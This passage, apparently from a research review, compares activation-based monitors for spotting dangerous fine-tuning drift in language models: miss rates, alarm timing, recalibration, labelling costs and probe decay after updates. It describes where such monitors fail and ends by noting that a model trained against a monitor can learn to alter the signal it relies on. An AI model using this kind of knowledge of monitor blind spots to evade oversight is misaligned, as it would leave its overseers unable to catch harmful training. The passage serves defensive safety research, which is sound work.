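A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the seven drifts, but a monitor that used only this axis missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, compared with four for the full set. The axis along which models move most does not necessarily separate dangerous training from safe training. For example, two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

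The rule for combining the traits mattered as much as the number of traits. The weighted sum, again equivalent to a single direction, did much worse than the random forest, which averages many decision trees and can respond to combinations of traits. The choice of directions mattered too. A random forest using seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The length of the drift, a scalar, caught about three quarters of dangerous checkpoints with few false alarms, because dangerous training usually moved the activations further than safe training did.

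In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor first raised an alarm at the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the 6% limit. It was early in four runs and late in four, so it is mainly useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test. Its calibration was also specific to the type of training. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA adapters, and when they fine-tuned all the weights instead, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it with data from that model, after which it missed 16.4%.

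### Labels and upkeep

Scalar signals are much easier to set up than directional monitors. Entropy needs no labelled failures, although the operator must recheck its threshold after further training. The probes that David and colleagues built needed labelled prompts from 29 datasets, and the trait monitor needed behavioural tests at 624 checkpoints from 48 training runs. A directional monitor also requires access to activations, and in some models activations add almost no information beyond what confidence provides.

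Directions need more maintenance after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision mostly left existing probes intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that detect whether a model will refuse or comply were comparatively stable. Duan recommends rechecking every activation monitor after fine-tuning. The default repair is to realign the monitor's direction to the updated model, which requires no new labels. A model trained against a monitor can also learn to alter the signal the monitor uses, whether it is a scalar or a direction.
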